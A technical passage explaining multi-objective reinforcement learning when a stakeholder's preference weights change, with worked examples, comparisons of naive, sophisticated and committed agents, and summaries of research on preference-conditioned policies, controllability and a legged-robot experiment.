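With a weighted sum, the manager can ignore what it has already earned when it decides how to continue. Let **R** be the vector of rewards so far, and let **F**₁ and **F**₂ be the expected future rewards of two ways to finish. Under the new weights **w**′, the difference between them is

**w**′ · (**R** + **F**₁) − **w**′ · (**R** + **F**₂) = **w**′ · (**F**₁ − **F**₂)

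and **R** drops out. With a non-linear utility function it stays, so the best way to finish can depend on what the manager has already earned.

An exact policy can deal with this too if its state includes the rewards so far, as in the algorithm by Peng and colleagues. The manager must also have recorded those rewards as a vector, because it can't work out the utility of its progress under the new preferences from the utility under the old ones alone. Even then, the values that Peng and colleagues' algorithm computes apply to only one utility function, so they have to be recomputed when the function changes.

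### The cost of changing course

The fourth source of loss is the switch itself. In Hayes and colleagues' example of military purchasing, a government that changes its plans has to pay to stop and start production lines and to retrain personnel. During the transition, its forces may also be unbalanced, with equipment that fits neither the old plan nor the new one. Hayes and colleagues conclude that a solution must keep policy optimal during the change as well as before and after it.

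If a switch costs c, measured in utility, the manager should make it only if

**w**′ · (**V**_new(s) − **V**_old(s)) > c

where s is the current state and both value vectors cover only what remains of the task. In the template example, changing from the cheap finish to the careful one gains 0.04. If briefing new reviewers costs 0.05, the manager should stay with the cheap finish, although the careful one is the better plan for someone who has yet to choose.

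Designers can include these losses in the vector reward and record in the state which workers are already briefed. An exact policy then weighs the losses correctly, but it still incurs them, and it may switch too often if it was computed on the assumption that each new set of weights will last. Suppose a switch loses 0.10 and gains 0.02 at every later step, so that it takes five steps to recover the loss. If the stakeholder has a 25% chance of going back to the old weights at each step, the new ones last four steps on average, and the manager would do better to wait.

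### Which weights count for past work

The figure of 0.54 for the template assumes that the final weights apply to everything, including money the manager saved while saving still mattered most. Someone could object that the first step was a good one by the standards of the time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare several ways to settle this. Let **r**₁, …, **r**_H be the vector rewards over H steps and **w**₁, …, **w**_H the weights in force at each step. Leaving out discounting, three of their rules become:

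- Initial weights: **w**₁ · (**r**₁ + … + **r**_H)
- Weights in force at the time: **w**₁ · **r**₁ + … + **w**_H · **r**_H
- Final weights: **w**_H · (**r**₁ + … + **r**_H)

The second rule needs the reward for each step separately. Suppose choosing the template earns (0.5, 0.2) in the first step. In the second step, the cheap finish adds (0.4, 0.2), and the careful finish adds (−0.2, 0.4) because it uses up some of the saving. Deep research earns (0, 0.5) in the first step and (0.2, 0.45) in the second. If the weights change from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.8) between the steps, the plans score as follows.

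| Plan | Initial weights | Weights at the time | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, cheap finish | **0.75** | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Template, careful finish | 0.39 | **0.69** | 0.54 |
| Deep research | 0.425 | 0.55 | **0.80** |

Each rule selects a different plan. The two rules that account for the new weights agree about the second step, because by then the manager can only improve what is left. They disagree about the first step, even when everyone knows the weights will change. The manager was right to choose the template if judged by the middle column, but wrong if judged by the last.

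Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every set of preferences the person might come to have. The report is such a problem, because the best plans for (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8) differ. They add that including the preferences in the state does not resolve the ambiguity. The agent can then observe the weights at each moment, but this doesn't settle which of them should count.

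The task sometimes determines which weights to judge by. A client uses a report only when it is complete and pays the whole bill at the end, so the final weights are a natural standard. But if a passenger wants a smooth ride in the morning and a fast one later in the day, the morning's comfort should be valued with the weights the passenger held then. The calculations below use the final weights.

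### Planning for a shift

The manager can also begin with a modular draft, made of separate parts that are easy to replace. A cheap finish then gives (0.8, 0.4), and a careful one gives (0.25, 0.85). If the weights stay the same, the modular draft scores 0.68, a little less than the template's 0.75. If they shift, it scores 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.73, far more than the template's 0.54.

If p is the probability of a shift, the expected utilities are

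template: 0.75(1 − p) + 0.54p = 0.75 − 0.21p

modular draft: 0.68(1 − p) + 0.73p = 0.68 + 0.05p

deep research: 0.425(1 − p) + 0.80p = 0.425 + 0.375p

The template is the best start if p is below about 0.27, and deep research is best if p is above about 0.78. Between those values the manager should write the modular draft.

No method that computes policies for fixed weights would find this. The convex coverage set still contains only the template with a cheap finish and deep research, because under any constant weights at least one of them beats both versions of the modular draft. The full Pareto front adds the modular draft with a careful finish, but not with a cheap finish, because the template with a cheap finish dominates it, (0.9, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.4). The valuable policy is to write a modular draft and then choose the finish according to the weights, which a fixed policy can't do. A set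 can therefore contain an optimal policy for every constant weight vector and still lack the best policy for weights that change.

Planning for the average weights fails for the same reason. With p = 0.5, the average weights are (0.45, 0.55). Under these weights, the template with the cheap finish scores 0.625, deep research scores 0.6125, and either version of the modular draft scores 0.58. A manager that planned this way would choose the template. Its expected score would be 0.645, counting its chance to change the finish, compared with 0.705 for the modular draft.

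To find such plans, designers can add the weights to the state. Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa (2023), in *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences*, build a combined state space of ordinary states and preferences, and their agent explores both together. Under the rule that uses the weights in force at the time, the Bellman equation for the combined state is

V(s, **w**) = max over actions a of E[**w** · **r** + γV(s′, **w**′)]

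The only new element is that **w**′, the next weight vector, may differ from **w**. Because the expectation covers both possibilities, the value of each first step reflects how well the agent could continue with and without a shift. If only the final weights count, the agent multiplies each reward by the expected final weights, given the current ones. Past rewards still don't affect its decisions, as long as its actions don't influence the weights.

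The equation needs a probability for each possible **w**′. A manager can have the weights in its state and still lack these probabilities. If its designers draw weights at random before each training task and then hold them constant, it learns to act as though **w**′ always equals **w**. It will respond to a shift but never prepare for one, so it will choose the template however likely a complaint is. Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa treat constant preferences as a limiting case of their model. Masters and colleagues suggest that a manager could infer new weights from a few corrections by the stakeholder, or change the weights in response to the stakeholder and let other agents solve the resulting tasks. Both ideas would speed up the response, but they would not by themselves make the manager write a modular draft in advance.

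A firm might estimate the probabilities from earlier projects by counting how often clients who ask for a cheap report later want a better one. The probabilities may also depend on events, since a client who sees a poor first draft is more likely to put weight on quality. If the stakeholder doesn't announce the weights, the agent has to work with a probability distribution over them, as in the method that *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao et al.) proposes. The combined state space also grows quickly with the number of objectives. If every weight is a multiple of 0.1, there are 66 weight vectors for three objectives and 1,001 for five, and an exact method must solve the problem for each of them in every state.

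Overestimating p can do less harm than underestimating it. A manager that estimates p at 0.5 when it is 0.1 writes a modular draft and loses 0.044 compared with the template. One that treats a shift as impossible when p is 0.9 loses about 0.20.

If the firm has no estimate, it can prepare for the worst case. The modular draft guarantees at least 0.68, against 0.54 for the template and 0.425 for deep research. Compared with the best start in hindsight, it loses 0.07 whether or not the weights shift, while the template can lose 0.26 and research 0.325. *Time-Consistent Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via a Bellman–Isaacs Weight-Adversary Recursion* (2026) applies worst-case reasoning at every step of a task. An imaginary adversary adjusts the weights as the agent acts, with a penalty for abrupt changes. The size of the penalty determines how cautious the agent becomes. In the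 report example, if the penalty for shifting the weights is more than 0.14, the adversary can no longer push the template's score plus the penalty below the modular draft's 0.68, so the manager goes back to the template. On standard test problems, the resulting policies coped better with step-by-step changes than ordinary policies that take the weights as an input. The researchers tested them against separately trained adversaries, so the policies couldn't succeed merely by being good against the one from training.

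### Naive, sophisticated and committed choice

Economists and philosophers studied agents with changing preferences long before anyone trained such agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general difficulty as a series of choices that each seem to serve a person's concerns well but together serve them badly. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz analysed people who make a plan and later prefer to abandon it. As remedies, he considered binding oneself in advance and choosing only plans that one will actually follow.

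Skalse and Abate define these ideas for Markov decision processes in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025). A naive agent makes the best plan by its current preferences, takes the first step and then plans again, without considering that its preferences may have changed by then. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and chooses the best first step given that prediction. A committed agent, which they call "resolute", makes the best plan at the start and carries it out even if its preferences change.

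Their example is a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefit a step after that gives 30. The agent discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than the 0 for going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. The naive agent buys a membership and never uses it. The sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy one. The committed agent buys the membership and exercises.

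If a manager's weights are (0.7, 0.3) and the manager knows for certain that they will change to (0.2, 0.8), the same three approaches lead to three different reports.

| Approach | What the manager does | Score by initial weights | Score by final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Template, careful finish | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Sophisticated | Modular draft, careful finish | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Committed | Template, cheap finish | 0.75 | 0.50 |

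The sophisticated manager still aims to do well by the initial weights, and it picks the modular draft because a later careful finish will do the least damage by those weights. Deep research comes a very close second, at 0.425. A manager that planned for the final weights would have chosen deep research and scored 0.80. To serve the stakeholder's later wishes, then, the manager must adopt them as its own aim as well as foresee them.

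Measured by the initial weights, a manager that can commit scores 0.32 higher than the sophisticated one. Commitment is hard for people but easy for software, because its designers can stop it from accepting new weights. Whether they should depends on why the weights changed. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She first asked for a committed agent, and there is at least a case for honouring that request. In contrast, a firm that finds its client is more demanding than it thought has learned something about the job, and a manager that kept the old weights would produce the wrong report.

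### Inconsistent plans without a change of mind

In these examples, the stakeholder changes the weights. An agent's plans can also fail when nobody's preferences have changed, and a designer might then wrongly blame a change in weights.

One cause is the way the agent discounts. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, restate a result by Strotz that if discounting depends only on how far away a reward is, the exponential form γᵗ is the only one under which an agent never revises its plan merely because time has passed. They describe an agent that looks two steps ahead and can claim a reward that grows while it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. At every step it prefers to wait once more, so it never collects anything. They also prove a limit on the loss from inconsistent discounting, judged from the start, that shrinks as the agent's discounting at successive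 steps becomes more alike.

Non-linear utility can have the same effect, even with exponential discounting. Suppose a firm wants to maximize the lower of its two average scores over many reports, which is a case of SER. For half of the reports, the only option is a cheap one worth (0.8, 0.2). For the other half, the manager can choose a thorough report worth (0.2, 0.8) or a balanced one worth (0.5, 0.5). The thorough reports bring the averages to (0.5, 0.5), while the balanced ones bring them to (0.65, 0.35), so the manager should plan to write thorough reports. But if it replans when it reaches one of these choices, and considers only what can still happen in that report, it will abandon the better policy and choose the balanced version, because the lower score is 0.5 for that version and 0.2 for the thorough one.

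Philosophers disagree about what such reversals prove. In the 1980s, the economist Peter Hammond used them as an argument against the preferences that produce them. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended committed choice, arguing that it can be rational to carry out a plan because one has adopted it. In practice, the firm needs committed choice, because its goal concerns the average over all reports and it reaches that goal only if the manager sticks to the plan in each one.

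### Objectives with different time preferences

A third cause is specific to agents with several objectives. Their plans can be inconsistent when the objectives have different discount factors, even if each objective is discounted exponentially. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares little today about future play. Work earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent weights the two discounted totals equally and adds them.

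| Plan | Total value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. The next day the agent faces the same choice with the same weights, so it again decides to play once and work from tomorrow. It makes the same decision every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

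Pitis proves that this is unavoidable under a few plausible conditions. The individual and combined preferences must all satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. If every objective is indifferent between two options, the combination must be too. And today's preferences about tomorrow's actions must match tomorrow's. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the first two conditions make the combined value a weighted sum, V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, apart from a constant. The third gives V₁, V₂ and V a Bellman equation each, with discount factors γ₁, γ₂ and γ. Both can hold for all possible preferences only if

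w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

so if both weights are non-zero, the two discount factors must be equal. When they differ, no fixed weights satisfy all the conditions.

The solution is for the agent to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after each step. In the example, the weights on play and work both start at 1, then become 0.5 and 0.9. On the second day, working forever is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. If a designer held the weights constant to keep the agent's preferences stable, the agent would put off work every day. Updating the weights requires adding only one number per objective to the agent's state.

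An agent that follows this rule forever is committed, and its first set of preferences determines everything it does later. Pitis considers this a poor way to treat people whose preferences really change, and proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the agent mixes the weights carried over from the past with people's current weights, in proportions η and 1 − η. If η = 1, the agent keeps the initial preferences forever, and if η = 0, it uses only the current ones.

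Pitis tries this on a version of the example in which preferences shift gradually over the first ten steps, until the agent values only occasional play, at most once every ten steps.

| η | What the agent does | Value by the initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
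| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.9, the agent gives up only about 3% of the best possible value under the initial preferences, and from the sixteenth step onward it does what the later preferences favour. The loss is this small because discounting makes the distant future count for almost nothing under the initial preferences. In a two-step task like the report, the value under both the first and last sets of weights depends on the same few decisions, so improving the result under one set reduces it under the other by much more than in this longer task.

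## One policy that takes the weights as an input

A preference-conditioned policy is a single neural network that receives the weight vector along with the state, so what it learns under one set of weights can help it under others. For example, a manager has to know how to split a report into tasks and what each worker can do, whatever the stakeholder wants. If it stored a separate policy for every trade-off, it would have to learn these things again for each one. With a single policy, when the stakeholder changes the weights, the manager inputs the new ones and doesn't need retraining.

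A policy that takes the weights as an input maximises a weighted sum without fixing the weights in advance, so it belongs to neither of the two groups that Masters and colleagues say will fail. It can still fail for other reasons, either because training did not prepare it for the new weights or because it learned to ignore them.

### Training on any weights from the same experience

In the version based on Q-learning, the network receives a state s and a weight vector **w**. For each action a it outputs a vector **Q**(s, a; **w**), which estimates the total for each objective if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can under **w**. The agent chooses the action with the highest **w** · **Q**(s, a; **w**).

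Training draws on a replay buffer, a store of past steps that records the state, the action, the reward vector and the next state. To learn from a stored step under weights **w**, the algorithm computes a target

**y** = **r** + γ**Q**(s′, a\*; **w**)

where a\* is the action with the highest weighted total in the next state s′. It then adjusts the network to bring **Q**(s, a; **w**) closer to **y**. The weights in this calculation don't have to be the ones that were in force when the agent took the step, because the environment responds to actions and not to weights. A step from a cheap report can therefore also teach the manager something about careful reports.

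The network has to estimate a separate vector for each **w**. A simpler design would learn the best attainable value of each objective separately and weight the results afterwards, but those values may come from incompatible plans. In the two-step report, starting with a template can lead to a cost saving of 0.9 or a quality of 0.6, but not both. With weights of (0.4, 0.6), the simpler design would rate the template at 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72 and prefer it to deep research at 0.65, even though the template can score at most 0.60. When Abels and colleagues tried this design in 2019, its regret was more than twice that of an ordinary network that they kept retraining.

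### Learning while the weights keep changing

Abels and colleagues wanted an agent that learns while the weights change and performs well in the meantime. This raises the problem of which weights to practise. If the network trains only on the current ones, it can forget how to act under earlier ones. If it trains only on weights drawn from the past, it is slow to adapt to the latest change. Their conditioned network does both for every stored step:

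loss = ½|**y**(**w**_now) − **Q**(s, a; **w**_now)| + ½|**y**(**w**_past) − **Q**(s, a; **w**_past)|

Here **w**_past is a random choice from the weight vectors the agent has met before, and **y**(**w**) is the target for weights **w**.

The replay buffer causes a second problem. A standard buffer discards its oldest episodes when full, so after a long period in which cost mattered most, it holds almost only cheap reports. If quality then becomes important, the network has few careful reports to learn from. Diverse experience replay reserves half of the buffer for variety. When an episode drops out of the main half, the algorithm compares its return vector with those in the reserve and keeps the episodes whose returns lie furthest from their neighbours.

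The reserve stores whole episodes because a reward often depends on a long sequence of earlier actions, and if some are missing, it is hard to learn which actions led to the reward. Two existing schemes that select individual steps did worse in the same experiments, and one of them more than doubled the conditioned network's late regret.

Abels and colleagues designed Minecart for these experiments. A cart starts at a base, drives to one of five mines, digs up two kinds of ore and brings them back to sell. The reward vector has one entry for each ore and one for fuel, and the weights act as the day's prices. The agent has six actions and receives only images of the scene. It earns nothing for ore until it returns to the base, and the yield of each dig is random. Seven policies are enough for all possible weights. One keeps the cart at the base when fuel is too expensive, and the other six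 send it to one of three mines, either quickly or slowly.

The researchers changed the weights in two ways. For rare shifts, they drew new weights every 50,000 steps. For constant shifts, they moved the weights steadily towards a random target over ten episodes, then towards another. The table gives the mean regret per episode, averaged over ten runs. The figures for rare shifts cover the last 250,000 steps, and those for constant shifts cover the whole of training.

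| Method | Rare shifts, standard replay | Rare shifts, diverse replay | Constant shifts, standard replay | Constant shifts, diverse replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network retrained on current weights | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.398 | 0.430 |
| Separate stored networks | 0.139 | 0.063 | 0.718 | 0.746 |
| Conditioned network | 0.184 | 0.068 | 0.222 | 0.219 |
| Conditioned, trained on current weights only | 0.316 | 0.088 | 0.221 | 0.240 |
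| Conditioned, trained on past weights only | 0.218 | 0.102 | 0.278 | 0.287 |

Under rare shifts, the conditioned network with diverse replay cut regret from 0.275 to 0.068. Much of that reduction came from the replay buffer, since the same network with standard replay only reached 0.184. Separate stored networks, a neural version of Natarajan and Tadepalli's method, did just as well with diverse replay but took longer to reach that level.

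When the preference weights shifted constantly, the conditioned network did better than the set of stored networks. No stored network had enough time to learn accurate values for its weights, so the algorithm kept returning to old networks whose values it overestimated. The conditioned network trained without interruption and ended close to the optimum. This is the best evidence in the early literature that policy sets can fail when weights shift online, but it applies only to sets that an agent builds during the shifts, because a set completed beforehand would already have accurate values.

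### Envelope Q-learning

The conditioned network can find a good policy but fail to use it for the weights it suits. Suppose that only cost and quality count, and that halfway through training the manager has matched two routes to the wrong weights. It plans to follow route A under weights of (0.3, 0.7), for a total of 0.55, and route C under weights of (0.7, 0.3). Route C would total 0.725 under the first weights, but the update for those weights uses only the network's output for those weights, so the manager has to discover C again.

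Also in 2019, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, proposed a remedy called envelope Q-learning. Its target searches over other weight vectors **w**′ as well as over actions:

**y** = **r** + γ**Q**(s′, a\*; **w**′\*), where a\* and **w**′\* maximise **w** · **Q**(s′, a; **w**′)

In the example, the update for (0.3, 0.7) checks the network's choice under (0.7, 0.3), which is route C, and uses it immediately. This resembles generalised policy improvement, but it compares the network's outputs for other weights instead of stored policies, and does so during training.

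Yang and colleagues prove that each exact update reduces the largest error in utility, over all states, actions and weights, to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds of updates reduce the error to less than a tenth of its original size. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which can only approximate the updates. In practice the algorithm searches only a random sample of weight vectors.

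Training also needs a more careful loss. The best value vector can jump as the weights change, which makes the squared distance between **y** and **Q** hard to minimise. Yang and colleagues therefore combine it with the error in the weighted total:

loss = (1 − λ)‖**y** − **Q**‖² + λ|**w** · **y** − **w** · **Q**|

λ rises slowly from 0 to 1 during training, so the network first learns to predict realistic totals for each objective, then mainly learns to predict the utility accurately.

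The experiments compared the envelope method with a conditioned network equivalent to the one from Abels and colleagues. In one test, an agent walks down a branching tree to one of 64 fruits, which differ in six nutrients, and each fruit is the best choice for some weights. The envelope agent's utility was 0.6% below the optimum on average, against 1.6% for the older method. On Deep Sea Treasure, which had only ten treasures, the two were almost equal. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, the envelope agent's average utility was about twice the older method's (321 against 163), though the results varied widely over five runs. Both methods did worse on a tree with 128 fruits, so using a single network doesn't remove the difficulty of having many optimal policies.

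### A multi-objective version of PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy's action probabilities directly. It trains an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which predicts how well the agent will do from each state. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, it has a positive advantage and PPO makes it more likely.

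Terekhov and Gulcehre extended PPO to several objectives in 2024. As *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* describes the method, both networks receive the weights, and the critic predicts a separate value for each objective. The advantage of an action is then a vector **A**, and training increases

E[log π(a | s; **w**) × (**w** · **A**)]

The same experience can push the policy in opposite directions depending on the weights. Suppose that ordering a second review has advantages of −0.1 for cost saving, −0.05 for speed and 0.2 for quality. Under weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the weighted advantage is −0.03, so the manager learns to order fewer second reviews. Under (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), it is 0.09, so the manager learns to order more.

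PPO also limits, or "clips", how much credit an action can earn from one large change in its probability. *PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026), a study of a walking robot, weights the advantages before clipping, because clipping each one first gives a different result. For example, suppose two equally weighted objectives have advantages of 1 and −1, and the action has become 1.3 times as likely. With weighting first, the advantages cancel and the action has no effect on training. With the study's clipping limit of 12%, clipping first gives 1.12 and −1.3, which average −0.09, so training would discourage an action that is neutral overall.

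Designers usually draw new random weights for each training episode and keep them fixed until it ends, so the network gets no training on weights that change mid-episode.

### Does the policy follow its weights?

A network can receive the weights and still make little use of them. Controllability is the degree to which changing the weights changes behaviour in the intended direction, and the usual measures of a policy set don't capture it. Suppose a manager responds to cost-heavy weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) with the careful route C, and to quality-heavy weights of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) with the cheap route A. A manager that swaps the two routes would match the weights correctly, but it would produce the same two value vectors and so have the same hypervolume. Expected utility would also be the same, since it assumes that the stakeholder always gets the best available policy. But under the first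 manager, the stakeholder gets totals of 0.37 and 0.52 instead of 0.72 and 0.67.

*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, published in May 2026, uses a rank correlation to test whether an objective's return rises with its weight. The researchers ran an agent with 30 evenly spaced weight vectors and, for each objective, compared the ranking of the weights with the ranking of the returns. A correlation of 1 means that a higher weight always came with a higher return, 0 means that there was no consistent relationship, and −1 means that a higher weight always came with a lower return.

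They used three games: Tetris, a version of Snake with many snakes, and a battle between two teams. In each game they compared multi-objective PPO with two agents that don't receive the weights, one of them trained by ordinary PPO. They trained 30 copies of each agent and evaluated the best-playing copy of each.

| Game | Objective | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines at once | 0.87 |
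| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.70 |
| Snake | Eating food | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eating the remains of other snakes | −0.66 |
| Snake | Avoiding death | 0.96 |
| Team battle | Avoiding death | 0.52 |
| Team battle | Gaining experience | 0.74 |
| Team battle | Destroying towers | 0.06 |

The agent followed its weights fairly well in Tetris. In Snake, it generally ate fewer remains when asked to eat more, but its response on survival was almost perfect. An average over the three objectives would have hidden this difference. The correlations for food and towers were too weak to distinguish from chance.

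Hypervolume and expected utility both favoured ordinary PPO in Snake and the team battle, although that agent can't respond to the weights. Someone who chose an agent by these measures could therefore end up with one that users can't steer. The scores are partly justified, because PPO did achieve higher returns there, and many users may be better served by a skilled agent that ignores the weights than by a less skilled one that follows them. The difference in expected utility in Snake was tiny, though, at 1.990 against 1.971.

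The researchers suggest that reward design, training or the game itself may explain the poor results. The units of the rewards could be one cause. A snake earns 0.01 for eating remains and loses 1 when it dies, so even with a weight of 0.9 on remains and 0.05 on survival, avoiding one death is worth more than eating remains five times.

A low correlation between an objective's weight and its return doesn't prove that a policy ignores the weights. If the stakeholder's weights move from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the weight on speed rises from 0.2 to 0.3, but the weight on quality rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The best route changes from A to C, so an optimal policy's return on speed falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Under a weighted sum, an optimal policy's return on an objective can't fall if that objective's weight rises while the other weights keep their proportions, so varying the weights this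 way would be a fairer test. Where the optimum is known, regret under the requested weights directly measures how well the policy follows them.

### How hindsight relabelling narrows a policy

A policy can lose controllability if it is trained on too narrow a range of weights, and hindsight relabelling, a popular method for learning from less data, can cause this. The method was developed for tasks with goals. If a robot moves a block to the wrong place, the algorithm changes the recorded goal to the place the block reached, so the failure becomes a successful example. Some researchers have applied the same idea to weights. The algorithm replaces the weights the agent was given with the trade-off it achieved, rescaled to sum to 1.

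In September 2026, Bonin, Strickland and Durand tested this in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, using four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, mostly walking, hopping and swimming robots. They first found that the standard formula sets negative returns to zero before rescaling, so an objective that is always negative, such as an energy penalty, never gets any weight. On the four tasks with such a penalty, between 86% and 100% of the new labels were uninformative. Correcting the formula removed the harm entirely on one of the tasks.

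With the corrected formula, relabelling still reduced performance in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task. It improved performance in one and made no clear difference in the other 16. The largest drop was about four times the typical variation between runs.

Unlike reaching a place, which shows how to get there, producing a trade-off doesn't show that anyone would want it. Early in training, a hopping robot falls over almost immediately, whatever preference weights it is given. The algorithm relabels all those attempts with roughly the same trade-off, so the network repeatedly trains on that one. Bonin and colleagues call the result preference coverage collapse. In the settings where relabelling did harm, utility fell below 90% of its normal level for an average of 69% of weight vectors.

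The researchers ruled out inaccurate training targets as the cause. Prediction errors were usually smaller on the relabelled data, so the networks had learned the narrow range well but the rest poorly. On one hopping task, relabelling half of the steps did no damage, but relabelling all of them did severe damage. Keeping the original weights on even a minority of steps was enough to preserve coverage.

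The repair takes one line of code. Instead of replacing the requested weights, the algorithm mixes them with the achieved trade-off:

**w**_used = 0.75**w**_requested + 0.25**w**_achieved

If the stakeholder asked for (0.2, 0.8) and the agent achieved (0.9, 0.1), the network trains on (0.375, 0.625). Training this way restored performance in 16 of the 19 harmed settings and reduced the share of neglected weights from 69% to 6%, but it made one previously unaffected setting worse. All the tasks had two or three objectives, so the results may not carry over to larger problems.

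The finding doesn't count against the methods of Abels et al. and Yang et al. Those methods also train on weights other than the original ones, but they draw these weights independently of what the agent achieved, which widens the range instead of narrowing it.

### Replacing jumps with gradual changes

Even a perfectly trained policy will change abruptly at a switching point if it maximises a weighted sum, and it will never select a policy like route D. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, address both limits by giving the network a different utility function. They use a smoothed form of Chebyshev scalarisation,

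u(**V**) = −τ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)/τ)

where **z** is the ideal point. As τ approaches 0, this approaches the ordinary rule, which looks only at the largest weighted shortfall. With a larger τ, the other shortfalls count too.

They prove that, if the policy may randomise and all weights are positive, each weight vector has exactly one best value vector. Every value vector on the Pareto front is best for some weights. As long as no weight comes too close to zero, the best value vector changes at most in proportion to the change in the weights.

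With speed left out and τ close to 0, the best policy at equal weights follows route A 60% of the time and route C 40%, which averages 0.62 on both cost and quality. If the weight on quality rises to 0.55, the share of route A falls to about 54%. A manager using a weighted sum would instead stay with A until the weight on quality reached 0.56, then switch entirely to C. The mixed policy changes gradually only on average, since each report still follows either A or C.

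To find these policies, the algorithm calculates how much a small gain on each objective would currently add to utility and uses the results as temporary weights. It improves the policy under those weights, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous policy, and then recalculates the weights. After k rounds, the shortfall in utility is at most proportional to 1/k.

The proofs apply to problems small enough for a table. Kubo and colleagues tested a neural version on eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions, where it had the best average rank of six methods on hypervolume. It also came first on expected utility, but the margin was too small to be conclusive. Neither measure tests whether the network gives users the trade-off they ask for, so that remains an open question.

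### Changing the weights on a real robot

In the PROMO experiments of October 2026, Mousa and colleagues tested controllability on hardware. They trained a four-legged robot in simulation with an extended version of multi-objective PPO, using three objectives: following movement commands, keeping the body stable and saving energy. They then ran the network on a real Unitree Go2 without retraining it.

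Walking also requires regular foot contact and a sensible posture, which an operator has no reason to trade away. The researchers made these requirements a fixed part of the reward that the weights didn't affect. When they made them a fourth objective instead, the share of simulated robots that fell rose from 6% to 21.8%, and the average rank correlation between weights and returns dropped from 0.74 to 0.45. Removing the requirements entirely raised hypervolume from 0.69 to 0.91, but the robot fell more often and followed its weights less closely.

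They also added a small reward for acting differently under different weights. At the strength they chose, this slightly reduced falls and left controllability about the same. At ten times that strength, hypervolume reached its highest level, but the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.48. The differences in behavior evidently also have to match the requested weights.

In simulation, the final policy had an average correlation of 0.84 over 100 weight vectors. About 7.5% of the robots fell, mostly under extreme weights. Training had never used a weight below 0.1, so some of these weights were outside the training range.

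On the real robot, the researchers compared equal weights with three settings that gave 0.8 to one objective and 0.1 to each of the others. They ran five trials of each setting under three kinds of command. The table shows how much each unequal setting improved its target outcome over equal weights.

| Objective with weight 0.8 | Outcome | Recorded commands | Fast, by joystick | Slow, by joystick |
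|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving energy | Energy per metre | 17.9% less | 30.4% less | 11.3% less |
| Following commands | Position error | 24.2% less | 25.5% less | 38.7% less |
| Stability | Largest tilt | 19.4% less | 59.0% less | 8.7% less |

All nine changes went in the intended direction. The largest, which the paper's summary highlights, come from trials that a person steered by joystick, so differences in steering may have contributed. The trials with recorded commands give the fairest comparison because the commands were identical for every setting. Those trials showed improvements of 18% to 24%.

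The results also depend on the measure used. With most of the weight on following commands, the robot's position was more accurate than under equal weights, but its speed matched the commands less well. In the fast trials, the position error was smaller under the stability setting (0.92 metres) than under the setting meant to reduce it (1.19 metres). Each condition had only five trials, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

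This is good evidence that a single network can handle an announced change of weights between tasks on a physical robot, without retraining. Mousa and colleagues kept the weights fixed during each run they report, so the experiments don't show what happens if an operator changes them while the robot is walking. The network would accept new weights at any of its roughly 50 decisions per second. But a robot that changes gait mid-stride may pass through postures that neither gait normally produces, and its training never included such a change.

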